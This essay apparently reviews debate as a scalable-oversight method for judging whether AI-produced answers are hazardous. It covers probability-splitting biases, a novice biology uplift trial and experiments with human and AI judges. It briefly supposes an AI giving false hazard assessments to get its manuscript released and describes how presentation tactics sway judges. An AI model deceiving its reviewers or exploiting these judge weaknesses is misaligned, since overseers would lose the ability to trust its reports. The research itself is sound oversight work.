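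Answers can combine in a similar way. One manuscript might prove that an attack on a cipher exists without showing how much computation it needs, and another might give a faster method for the attack's slowest stage without mentioning ciphers. Separate debates could correctly find that neither is dangerous alone. OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts contains about 260,000 pairs and 62 million sets of three, so nobody could hold a debate about each combination.

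A partial remedy is to judge each answer together with everything already public. The first manuscript released would then pass and the second would fail, so the verdict would depend on the order of release. In the debate itself, the hazard side should attack the step that combines the claims about each manuscript. It may be true that neither manuscript alone gives an attacker anything usable, but it is wrong to conclude that the two together don't.

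### How each side can move the total

How a debater divides the claim can change the resulting probability. If a route has five conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 0.5^5, or 3.1%. If the safe side splits every condition in two and the judge again assigns 50% to each, the calculated chance falls to 0.5^10, or 0.1%, even though the route is the same.

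The hazard side can do the reverse by adding routes. With ten independent routes at 3.1% each, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.031)^10 ≈ 27%.

The judge could therefore hear 0.1% from one debater and 27% from the other without either having made a mistake in multiplication.

The total depends heavily on whether the ten routes are independent. If they share four of their five conditions, such as a group that wants to cause harm and can pay for it, they mostly succeed or fail together, and the total is about 6%. The safe side can make the same mistake when it multiplies defences. Five safety systems that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were unrelated. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core because nobody had kept their electrical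 cables apart. Slovic and colleagues call this a common-mode failure and list failing to anticipate it among the ways experts become overconfident.

A careful judge could ask each debater to recalculate its estimate using the other's way of dividing the claim into parts. If the estimate moves from 0.1% to 27%, it depends mostly on how the claim was divided. That would at least warn the judge, though it would not show which figure to believe.

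### What people overlook in a list

People are not naturally careful about this. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people read a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The tree showed why a car might fail to start. Some people saw six named branches and a seventh for all other problems, while others saw the same tree without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

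People who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". They moved only a small part of them, as the figures that Slovic and colleagues give show:

| Who judged | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
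| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The figures in the last column come from people who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. The groups were small, however. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

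If the hazard side describes three routes to harm and fails to think of a fourth, the judge is like someone shown a fault tree with a branch missing. The judge will probably underestimate the chance of harm by an unlisted route, which makes a missed hazard more likely. People may make this error partly because they trust whoever drew the tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, credibility, alongside availability (a cause does not come to mind) and ambiguity. If trust matters, a judge who knows that both debaters want to win might do better than the students did.

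Splitting a branch has an effect as well. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, *s*, and the judged probability of *A* when the alternative is *B* is

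*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Unpacking a description, or naming the possibilities inside it, tends to increase its support. For example, if "a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" has 8, the judged probability of a catastrophe is 20%. If the hazard side names several routes to catastrophe and raises its support to 4, the probability becomes 4/12, or 33%. The safe side can then name ways an attempt might fail. If that raises the support for "no catastrophe" to 12, the probability falls to 25%. In both cases, the judge has learned only that certain possibilities exist.

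In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians brief clinical descriptions. The physicians, too, judged a patient's survival more likely when the different ways the patient might survive were listed.

Giving a probability for each part can reverse the effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. People rated how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered sliding scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The average was 56 for people who read about a single kind of flea and 61 for people who read a list of seven kinds. When the list also gave each kind's share of the 58%, such as 8%, the average fell to 48.

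In another of their experiments, people read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of patients by one mechanism. Adding that it caused them in a further 0.001% by a second mechanism lowered the average rating of how likely a headache was from 7.5 to 6.9 out of 10, even though the second mechanism made a headache slightly more likely.

So the hazard side would benefit from listing many routes without numbers, and the safe side from demanding a number for each. Both tactics sound reasonable. The people in Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments knew the correct total, which made their task easier than a judge's would be, but they had no opponent to point out how the presentation was influencing them. The experiments don't show whether two debaters, each unpacking its own side of the case, would cancel each other's influence or whether the debater with the longer list would have the advantage.

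### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called one version of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination for the 2016 election. Six stages at 50% each give a probability of about 1.6%, but Trump won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), a reply that quotes Yudkowsky's argument at length, sets out the argument's three parts.

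The most important requirement is that each stage's probability must assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. People find this hard even when they know to do it. For example, if half of all hostile groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of clearing any stage, and the rest have a 10% chance, the average chance at each stage is 50%. Multiplying that average across five stages gives 3.1%, but the correct figure is almost 30%, because a group that has cleared four stages is nearly certain to be skilled and so has about a 90% chance at the fifth.

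Yudkowsky also objected that forecasters forget alternative ways of reaching a stage, and that people give middling probabilities to almost anything. The errors from middling probabilities compound over a long list. If ten conditions each deserve 95%, multiplying them gives about 60%, but a cautious judge who gives each one 80% gets about 11%.

Yudkowsky had named jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an especially bad case. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Jefftk replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because only one seemed even slightly plausible to him. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine being in a world where several unlikely things have already happened. He also admitted that the many categories labelled "other" in his first version gave a 75% chance of failure by themselves.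 *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) agrees with Yudkowsky and claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low estimates for questions such as whether AI will take over.

The best argument for estimating by stages is jefftk's comparison with businesses. Companies often predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step, which he thinks works much better than guessing the final figure. But companies can check their estimates against what customers did and correct them. Reviewers of hazard claims would seldom have that chance, so they cannot assume their estimates are as accurate as a sales forecast just because the methods are similar.

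A judge should require the safe side to say which condition is unlikely to hold even if the earlier ones have held, and to defend that claim, rather than give it credit for the number of conditions it can name. The hazard side should likewise have to say what its routes have in common.

### Where developers draw the line

AI companies already divide hazard roughly when they decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at a model that could give novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known threat. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

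Each threshold fixes the user *u* and covers one part of the route. OpenAI did not require anyone to forecast how many novices want to cause harm, which removes the sub-claim that is hardest to check. But without that forecast, crossing a threshold does not show how likely a catastrophe is. The thresholds also apply to a model and everything it might answer, while a release decision concerns one answer, which could be dangerous to publish even if most of the model's answers are harmless.

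A judge still needs a way to measure "meaningful help." Companies have relied heavily on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and the leading models outperform experts on several that test biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But these benchmarks don't measure how well a model helps an untrained person do the work.

### A laboratory trial of novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that second claim directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants each worked alone in a laboratory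 for four hours a day on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes.

Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received an objective for each task and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. On the easiest core task, keeping human cells alive, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates on that task were 80% with AI and 62.5% without, and this difference was significant.

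Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also followed people through 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better on 21.

Either debater could use these figures without saying anything false. The safe side would cite 5.2% against 6.6% and say that AI gave no uplift. The hazard side would cite the 21 steps, or say that the trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold effect. It would also mention that Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise success from 6.6% to about 12%. The fair summary is that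 large uplift for novices in mid-2025 was unlikely and modest uplift was quite possible. A judge would need some training in statistics to reach that summary from two opposing speeches.

In the logs, the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong supplies for one of the core tasks, which may explain why they were not more useful. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what careful manual work looks like. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

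The trial covers only part of a route to harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a hostile group would have to acquire, and let people work on the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because the models were already becoming outdated. The participants also asked a chatbot for help with known techniques, while a superhuman answer might contain a technique that nobody knows, and the person best able to use it might be an expert. The trial is good evidence about one sub-claim for one kind of user. It also shows that such a sub-claim can be tested safely, though the test took eight weeks and required a laboratory.

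### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares those forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

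| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the work best but were furthest off, possibly because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues caution, though, that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. A judge in a debate about the trial would have had good reason to believe a virologist, and doing so would have meant overestimating the AI group's success rate by about 35 percentage points. When a sub-claim needs an experiment to settle it, it may be better for the judge to leave it open than to accept the guess of the more qualified expert.

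At least in 2025, forecasters expected too much of AI models in a laboratory but too little on written tests. Parry and colleagues note that the models' benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

In an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the same institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the catastrophe itself. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase depends partly on how well a written test predicts what people can do, which the laboratory trial called into question.

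Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028. It covered accidental as well as deliberate releases, and included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The median was again 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so either side in a debate could find a qualified person to support almost any figure. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed.

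They also asked how the risk would change if a future trial came out differently. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median risk was 0.3%. It was 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. These figures lie close to a straight line:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (share of novices who succeed).

On this reading, about two-thirds of the risk in the first case comes from sources that have little to do with AI-assisted novices, such as laboratory accidents and skilled groups. That would explain why a fivefold rise in novices' success only roughly doubles the total. The forecasters did not state such a formula, and medians from different people need not fit one. Still, debaters could show a judge a simple model like this, because it separates the part an experiment can measure from the parts that remain guesses.

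The trial could show within eight weeks that the forecasts of laboratory success were too high. The forecasts of an epidemic are much harder to test. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the annual risk were 0.3% and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone decide which forecaster had been right.

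## Experiments with human judges

In experiments on questions with known answers, debate has often helped human judges, usually modestly. Scores were highest when debaters could show the judge evidence that the judge could read and understand.

### Stories the judge had not read

Much of this research uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters, but not the judge, read the story, which makes them experts without any special training.

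Parrish and colleagues ran two early experiments with these questions in 2022 and reported the results in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. The debates may have been too short to help. A debater who speaks only once cannot reply to the other side, and in the invented debate about the cipher, the truth about the lemma became clear only after several replies.

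*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates and skilled debaters. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them students on its debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story, and the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everybody got right with unlimited time. General knowledge was little help, and in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

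One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, which the software marked as genuine. A full round could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop. In the consultancy comparison, one person argued for an answer picked at random and could write twice as much per turn, so judges had as much to read in each round as in a debate.

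Judges gave a probability for each answer and received a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they gave the right answer at the end and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who put 80% on the right answer lost 0.32 points, and one who put 80% on the wrong answer lost 2.32. Each extra round cost only 0.05, so a doubtful judge had good reason to keep asking.

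Michael and colleagues found that judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. The consultancies started four months later, but if judges improve with practice, the delay would have favoured consultancy.

In 46% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Reviewers could prevent the second mistake by requiring a judge who changes their mind to hear one more round.

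Consultancy failed for a different reason. In 52% of its wrong verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilled debaters to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This fits their finding that debate and consultancy did equally well when people were replaced by GPT-4, a 2023 AI model that was a weaker debater.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used stronger AI debaters on QuALITY questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. This 28-point gap is not comparable with the 10-point gap in the New York experiment, because the comparison group there heard from a consultant. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) summarises the finding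 that matters more for the future: human and AI judges both became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

That may not hold for every subject. Debate rewards a model for persuading the judge, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a fundamental tension in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In a debate about a story, a genuine quotation is probably the most persuasive evidence a debater can offer, and the story contains more good quotations for the right answer than for the wrong one. When neither side has anything to quote, persuasive skill may do less to help the judge reach the right answer.

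Another limitation is that the judges in these experiments lacked only the text, and could have answered the questions if they had been given an afternoon to read the story. Michael and colleagues point out that a debate that continued forever could reveal the whole story and remove the debaters' advantage. The reviewers of a 400-page manuscript already have the whole text, so a debater who quotes the lemma on page 212 shows them nothing new and still has to make them understand why it matters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues raise this objection in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and expect future AI systems to exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge. The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran did involve a gap in ability, and their honest experts had much more trouble.

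The experiments with stories therefore apply best to the parts of a hazard claim that depend on finding a document, such as an old paper that already contains the method. They give much less reason to trust a judge's decision about whether a new method works.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People knew nothing about the science-fiction stories in advance, but reviewers of a possible hazard may already have strong views about AI or the technology involved. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those beliefs. The questions were 121 true-or-false claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the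 claims against journal articles.

In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, a single copy argued for "true" or "false" and was right half the time. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes, and gave an answer before and after each session.

| Judges' beliefs | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
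|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised scores by about seven points among both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. In the mainstream group, debate finished 15 points ahead of consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered scores. Among sceptics, the final difference between the two methods was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

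The lone consultant did the most harm to judges who had started with the right answer. When it argued against that answer, only 49% of them kept it. Adding an opponent gave these judges some protection. Those with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was less effective at changing the minds of judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Judges who began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer corrected it in only a third of debates, compared with 42% of consultancies, though this difference, too, could be due to chance.

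Rahman and colleagues also measured whether judges knew when they were right. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering with 50% confidence would score 0.25, and a judge who was right 70% of the time and always said "70%" would score 0.21. Debate therefore produced much better confidence ratings than consultancy, but reviewers would have done slightly better to ignore the ratings and assume that every verdict had a 70% chance of being right.

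In a second study, AI models judged the same kinds of debate. Models told to take on the background and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without such instructions and 70.1% for the human judges. The reason for the models' improvement with these instructions is not obvious. Their training data may also have included the evidence about COVID-19, which could not happen with a new superhuman answer.

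A later version of the paper adds climate change to the human study. Across the two subjects, Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points. In both versions of the COVID-19 procedure, the AI systems could cite reference sources, so part of their advantage over the judge was again access to documents.

### An adviser who is usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is easy for debate to beat. In practice, reviewers would probably ask a strong AI model for its own answer, which might be right far more often. Researchers call this open consultancy because the AI chooses which answer to argue for.

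In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people against this harder standard. They first reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an AI model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But in the transcripts for a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up right averaged 4.5 turns, while those who ended up wrong averaged 5.6. People who did not talk to the model were right most often.

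Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses on the other 60, getting about 30 of those right, for a total of 70. A model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question also gets 70. If the person copies the model only on the 60 questions they don't know, they get 40 + 42 = 82, although they have never caught the model in a mistake. On superhuman answers, where the person knows nothing, the same strategy is right 70% of the time, no better than the model alone.

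The transcripts do not prove this explanation, since people may have talked longer because the questions were harder. The pattern did not appear in the QuALITY transcripts, where people had no prior knowledge to use.

In a pilot experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everybody could chat with the AI model GPT-3.5. Half also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model argued for each of the two possible answers. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw the debate were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The debate may have helped a little, but not enough to make people more accurate than the model they were supposed to check.

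In the main experiment, which did not include a debate, 106 freelance workers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions. They spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, or about 16 hours per worker. With each answer, half of the workers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it. Workers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

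People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though they moved less towards its wrong answers than its right ones. Some treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant reported finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contrary evidence is weak evidence that an answer is correct when the person searching doesn't know where to look. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested research questions would have helped a beginner find its mistakes.

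Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, which found that when an AI system was better than people at a task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any method of scalable oversight had beaten open consultancy. They had not tried a debate of several rounds themselves. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-wrote, studies free-form debate, the loosely structured kind that had caused trouble in the physics experiments.

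Reviewers still should not simply ask an AI whether its manuscript is dangerous and believe the reply. Experts could measure that GPT-4 was right 75% of the time about law, surgery and Lojban. Nobody has measured how often an AI is right about hazards, and one that wanted the manuscript released could give a false answer whenever it mattered. But experiments have not yet shown that debate has an advantage over a truthful adviser. Reviewers who use debate should also keep the judge from learning what the AI that wrote the manuscript thinks of it. Recchia and colleagues warn that even a judge who only guesses the model's opinion may lean towards it before the debate begins.

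### Debates about unfamiliar science

The largest experiment with human judges comes closer to testing a gap in ability between debaters and judges. Carro and colleagues analysed the decisions of 507 people on ten scientific and technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong AI model from late 2025. They had no text that was hidden from the judges and relied on what the model already knew.

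Each subject had ten questions, each with one true statement and one false statement of similar length and detail. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and then gave up on it. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. Judges picked a statement, read a finished debate of at most 600 words and picked again. Those in the consultancy group could question the consultant, but those in the debate group could not question the debaters.

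Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in consultancy. In the debate group, 19 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and four switched from right to wrong. In consultancy, 16 switched to a right answer and 18 to a wrong one.

The debate gave people useful information. Of the 38 people who started with the right answer, only four switched to the wrong one. About half would have switched if reading the debate had simply made people answer at random, which would also have raised the group's average, since it began below 50%. Even so, 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and the final scores alone would not show a clear difference between debate and consultancy either.

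Two other groups went through the same first steps before they discussed the question with others. After reading the debate, their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, compared with 16.3 in the main group. Across the three groups, which included about 320 people, accuracy rose from roughly 49% to 59%. That final figure is clearly above chance, and ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the main group's 16.

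In the main group, people who started with a false belief about the whole subject, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft, improved the most. They went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, while people who started with the true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Most people with the false belief were still wrong after a debate in which one side had argued against it. A reviewer who is mistaken about how a field works may need more than 600 words.

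Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helped judges answer a different question on the same subject. For example, after the debate about the 1970s ban, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this group were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49% to 67%. This is close to the score of people who answered the question they had read about, but the interval is wide enough that the debate may not have helped at all.

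These scores are low compared with the 84% and 88% in the experiments with stories, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use debate on superhuman answers. The formats differed in several ways, including the length of the debates and whether judges could ask questions, but we would expect such a drop if quotations had helped judges a lot in the story experiments. A debater can prove that a sentence appears in a story, but in Carro and colleagues' debates both sides could describe the history of Concorde with equal assurance, and the judge could not look it up.

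### Confidence, votes and discussion

Reviewers could act only on verdicts that the judge feels sure about. Carro and colleagues tried this on a pooled sample of people who had read debates. Overall, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who reported at least 75% confidence and 75.0% of those who reported at least 85%. The 85% threshold kept 27.6% of the judgments, so a review panel that used it would leave almost three-quarters of its cases undecided and still get a quarter of the others wrong.

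The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether the procedure had worked. It rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancy, even though accuracy fell slightly, but only from 58 to 68 in debate.

Voting produced the best results. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They counted each group's votes without letting its members talk. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the voter's confidence, so that one judge who is 95% confident outvotes two who are 40% and 45% confident. The weighted vote was right in 33 groups before the debate and 47 (65.3%) after it. The two-group difference between the methods is too small to recommend one over the other.

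If each judge is right 59% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority of three will be right about 63% of the time, so the observed benefit is about as large as expected. However, the groups were artificial, because Carro and colleagues formed them after the experiment from people who had never met.

Discussion is the more familiar way for a panel to reach a decision, and it added almost nothing:

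| Who discussed the debate | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion | Confidence before discussion | Confidence after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four people and a neutral coordinator | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 65.8 | 71.1 |
| One person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 71.1 | 76.1 |

The people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Afterward, they were about five points more confident but no more accurate. The small rise in accuracy in the group with AI models could be due to chance. Each of those models was instructed to defend one of the two statements, so the discussion partly continued the debate.

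By contrast, Carro and colleagues cite Navajas and colleagues (2018), who found that one minute of discussion in small groups improved on the combined judgments of people working independently. The task may explain the difference, since people estimating a number can compromise, while people choosing between two statements can only persuade one another or keep their own answers. For a release decision, it seems sensible to have judges record their votes before they talk, so that the record shows if a confident colleague talks them out of a correct verdict.

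### The question about mirror life

Carro and colleagues' ten topics included mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Scientists have made some mirror molecules but no mirror organism. One of the ten questions on this topic was about danger, and it is the closest these experiments came to a hazard judgment.

The true statement was that experts had expressed significant concern that such organisms could cause an ecological disaster, although nobody would be able to make them for decades. The false statement was that experts saw no reason to worry, because scientists had not even produced mirror proteins. Carro and colleagues assigned roughly equal numbers of people to each topic and picked the question at random, so only about five of the 507 would have judged this one.

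Even a perfect score on the question would show little about how well judges can assess hazards. The question is about what experts have said, which anyone can look up, and a judge can answer it without deciding whether the experts are right. The side arguing for the false answer also had to claim that nobody had made mirror molecules, so a judge could reject its case on a point of chemical history without thinking about danger.

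A judge who finds every new technology frightening would also have chosen the true statement. To separate good judgment from general alarm, an experiment would also need questions about technologies that sound dangerous but are not. Reviewers would care about the scores on both kinds of question, since questions about real dangers measure missed hazards and the added ones measure false alarms.

### Two options, a known answer and even odds

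In each of these debates, someone who knew the answer had written two options, exactly one of them correct, so a judge could find the truth by showing that the other was false. Michael and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Carro and colleagues matched their statements for plausibility.

In a debate over whether to release an answer, the right verdict may be one that neither side argues for. The answer might be dangerous only until banks replace a cipher, or safe to show to 50 specialists but not to publish. Scalable oversight is eventually supposed to handle open-ended work like this. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which someone who does not understand the science must then evaluate.

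Experimenters also chose questions with stable answers. Rahman and colleagues removed claims that depended heavily on the date and kept those that could be verified with reliable sources. This let them mark every verdict right or wrong, but it excluded forecasts like those in a hazard claim.

Experimenters could come closer by holding debates about a trial that has not finished. While Hong and colleagues were still testing whether AI models would help novices in the laboratory, two debaters could have argued in front of a judge about what the result would be, and eight weeks later the result would have shown who was right. Such a test would cover one part of a hazard claim but provide little evidence of how well a judge predicts rare catastrophes.

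Debaters also argued for true and false answers equally often, so a judge could treat the two sides as equally likely to be right. Dangerous answers are presumably much rarer than safe ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous and judges are right about 84% of each kind, their accuracy in the debates between skilled people. They would miss one or two of the dangerous answers and wrongly flag about 158 of the 990 safe ones. Only about one in 20 of the answers they flagged would be dangerous.

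An accuracy score also treats all mistakes as equal. The judge who wrongly believed that the United States had never had a supersonic market would have lost just as much for the opposite mistake. Reviewers might or might not accept 158 false alarms to avoid one missed hazard. Judges in these experiments were never told that one kind of mistake was worse than the other, so nobody knows how such an instruction would have changed their verdicts.

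## Experiments with weaker AI models as judges

Researchers use a weaker AI model in place of a person mainly because it costs less. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, compared with 507 verdicts from 507 people. Using an AI judge also lets researchers repeat a debate with one detail changed. Training debaters would hardly be possible without AI judges, because every practice debate needs a verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) add in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that AI companies might naturally use their previous model to judge the next one during training, in which case the AI would be the real judge and not a substitute for a person.

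A weaker model is a flawed substitute for a human judge because its design and training data are often similar to those of the debaters. It may therefore have information that a civil servant lacks, and different tricks may mislead it.

### AI judges gained less than people

Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same kind of science and technology debates that had helped people. The table gives the share of right answers for each of six of the judges.

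| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, are statistically significant. The contrast with people may be partly due to different starting points. The people in the main debate group began at about 41%, while most of these models already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve. That cannot explain the result for Gemma-3-4B, which began well ahead of the people and ended no better than a coin toss.

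A judge of a superhuman answer would probably start from ignorance, as the people did, so the high scores in the table are not very reassuring. The result for Gemma-3-4B is more worrying because the gap between debaters and judge was among the widest in the table.

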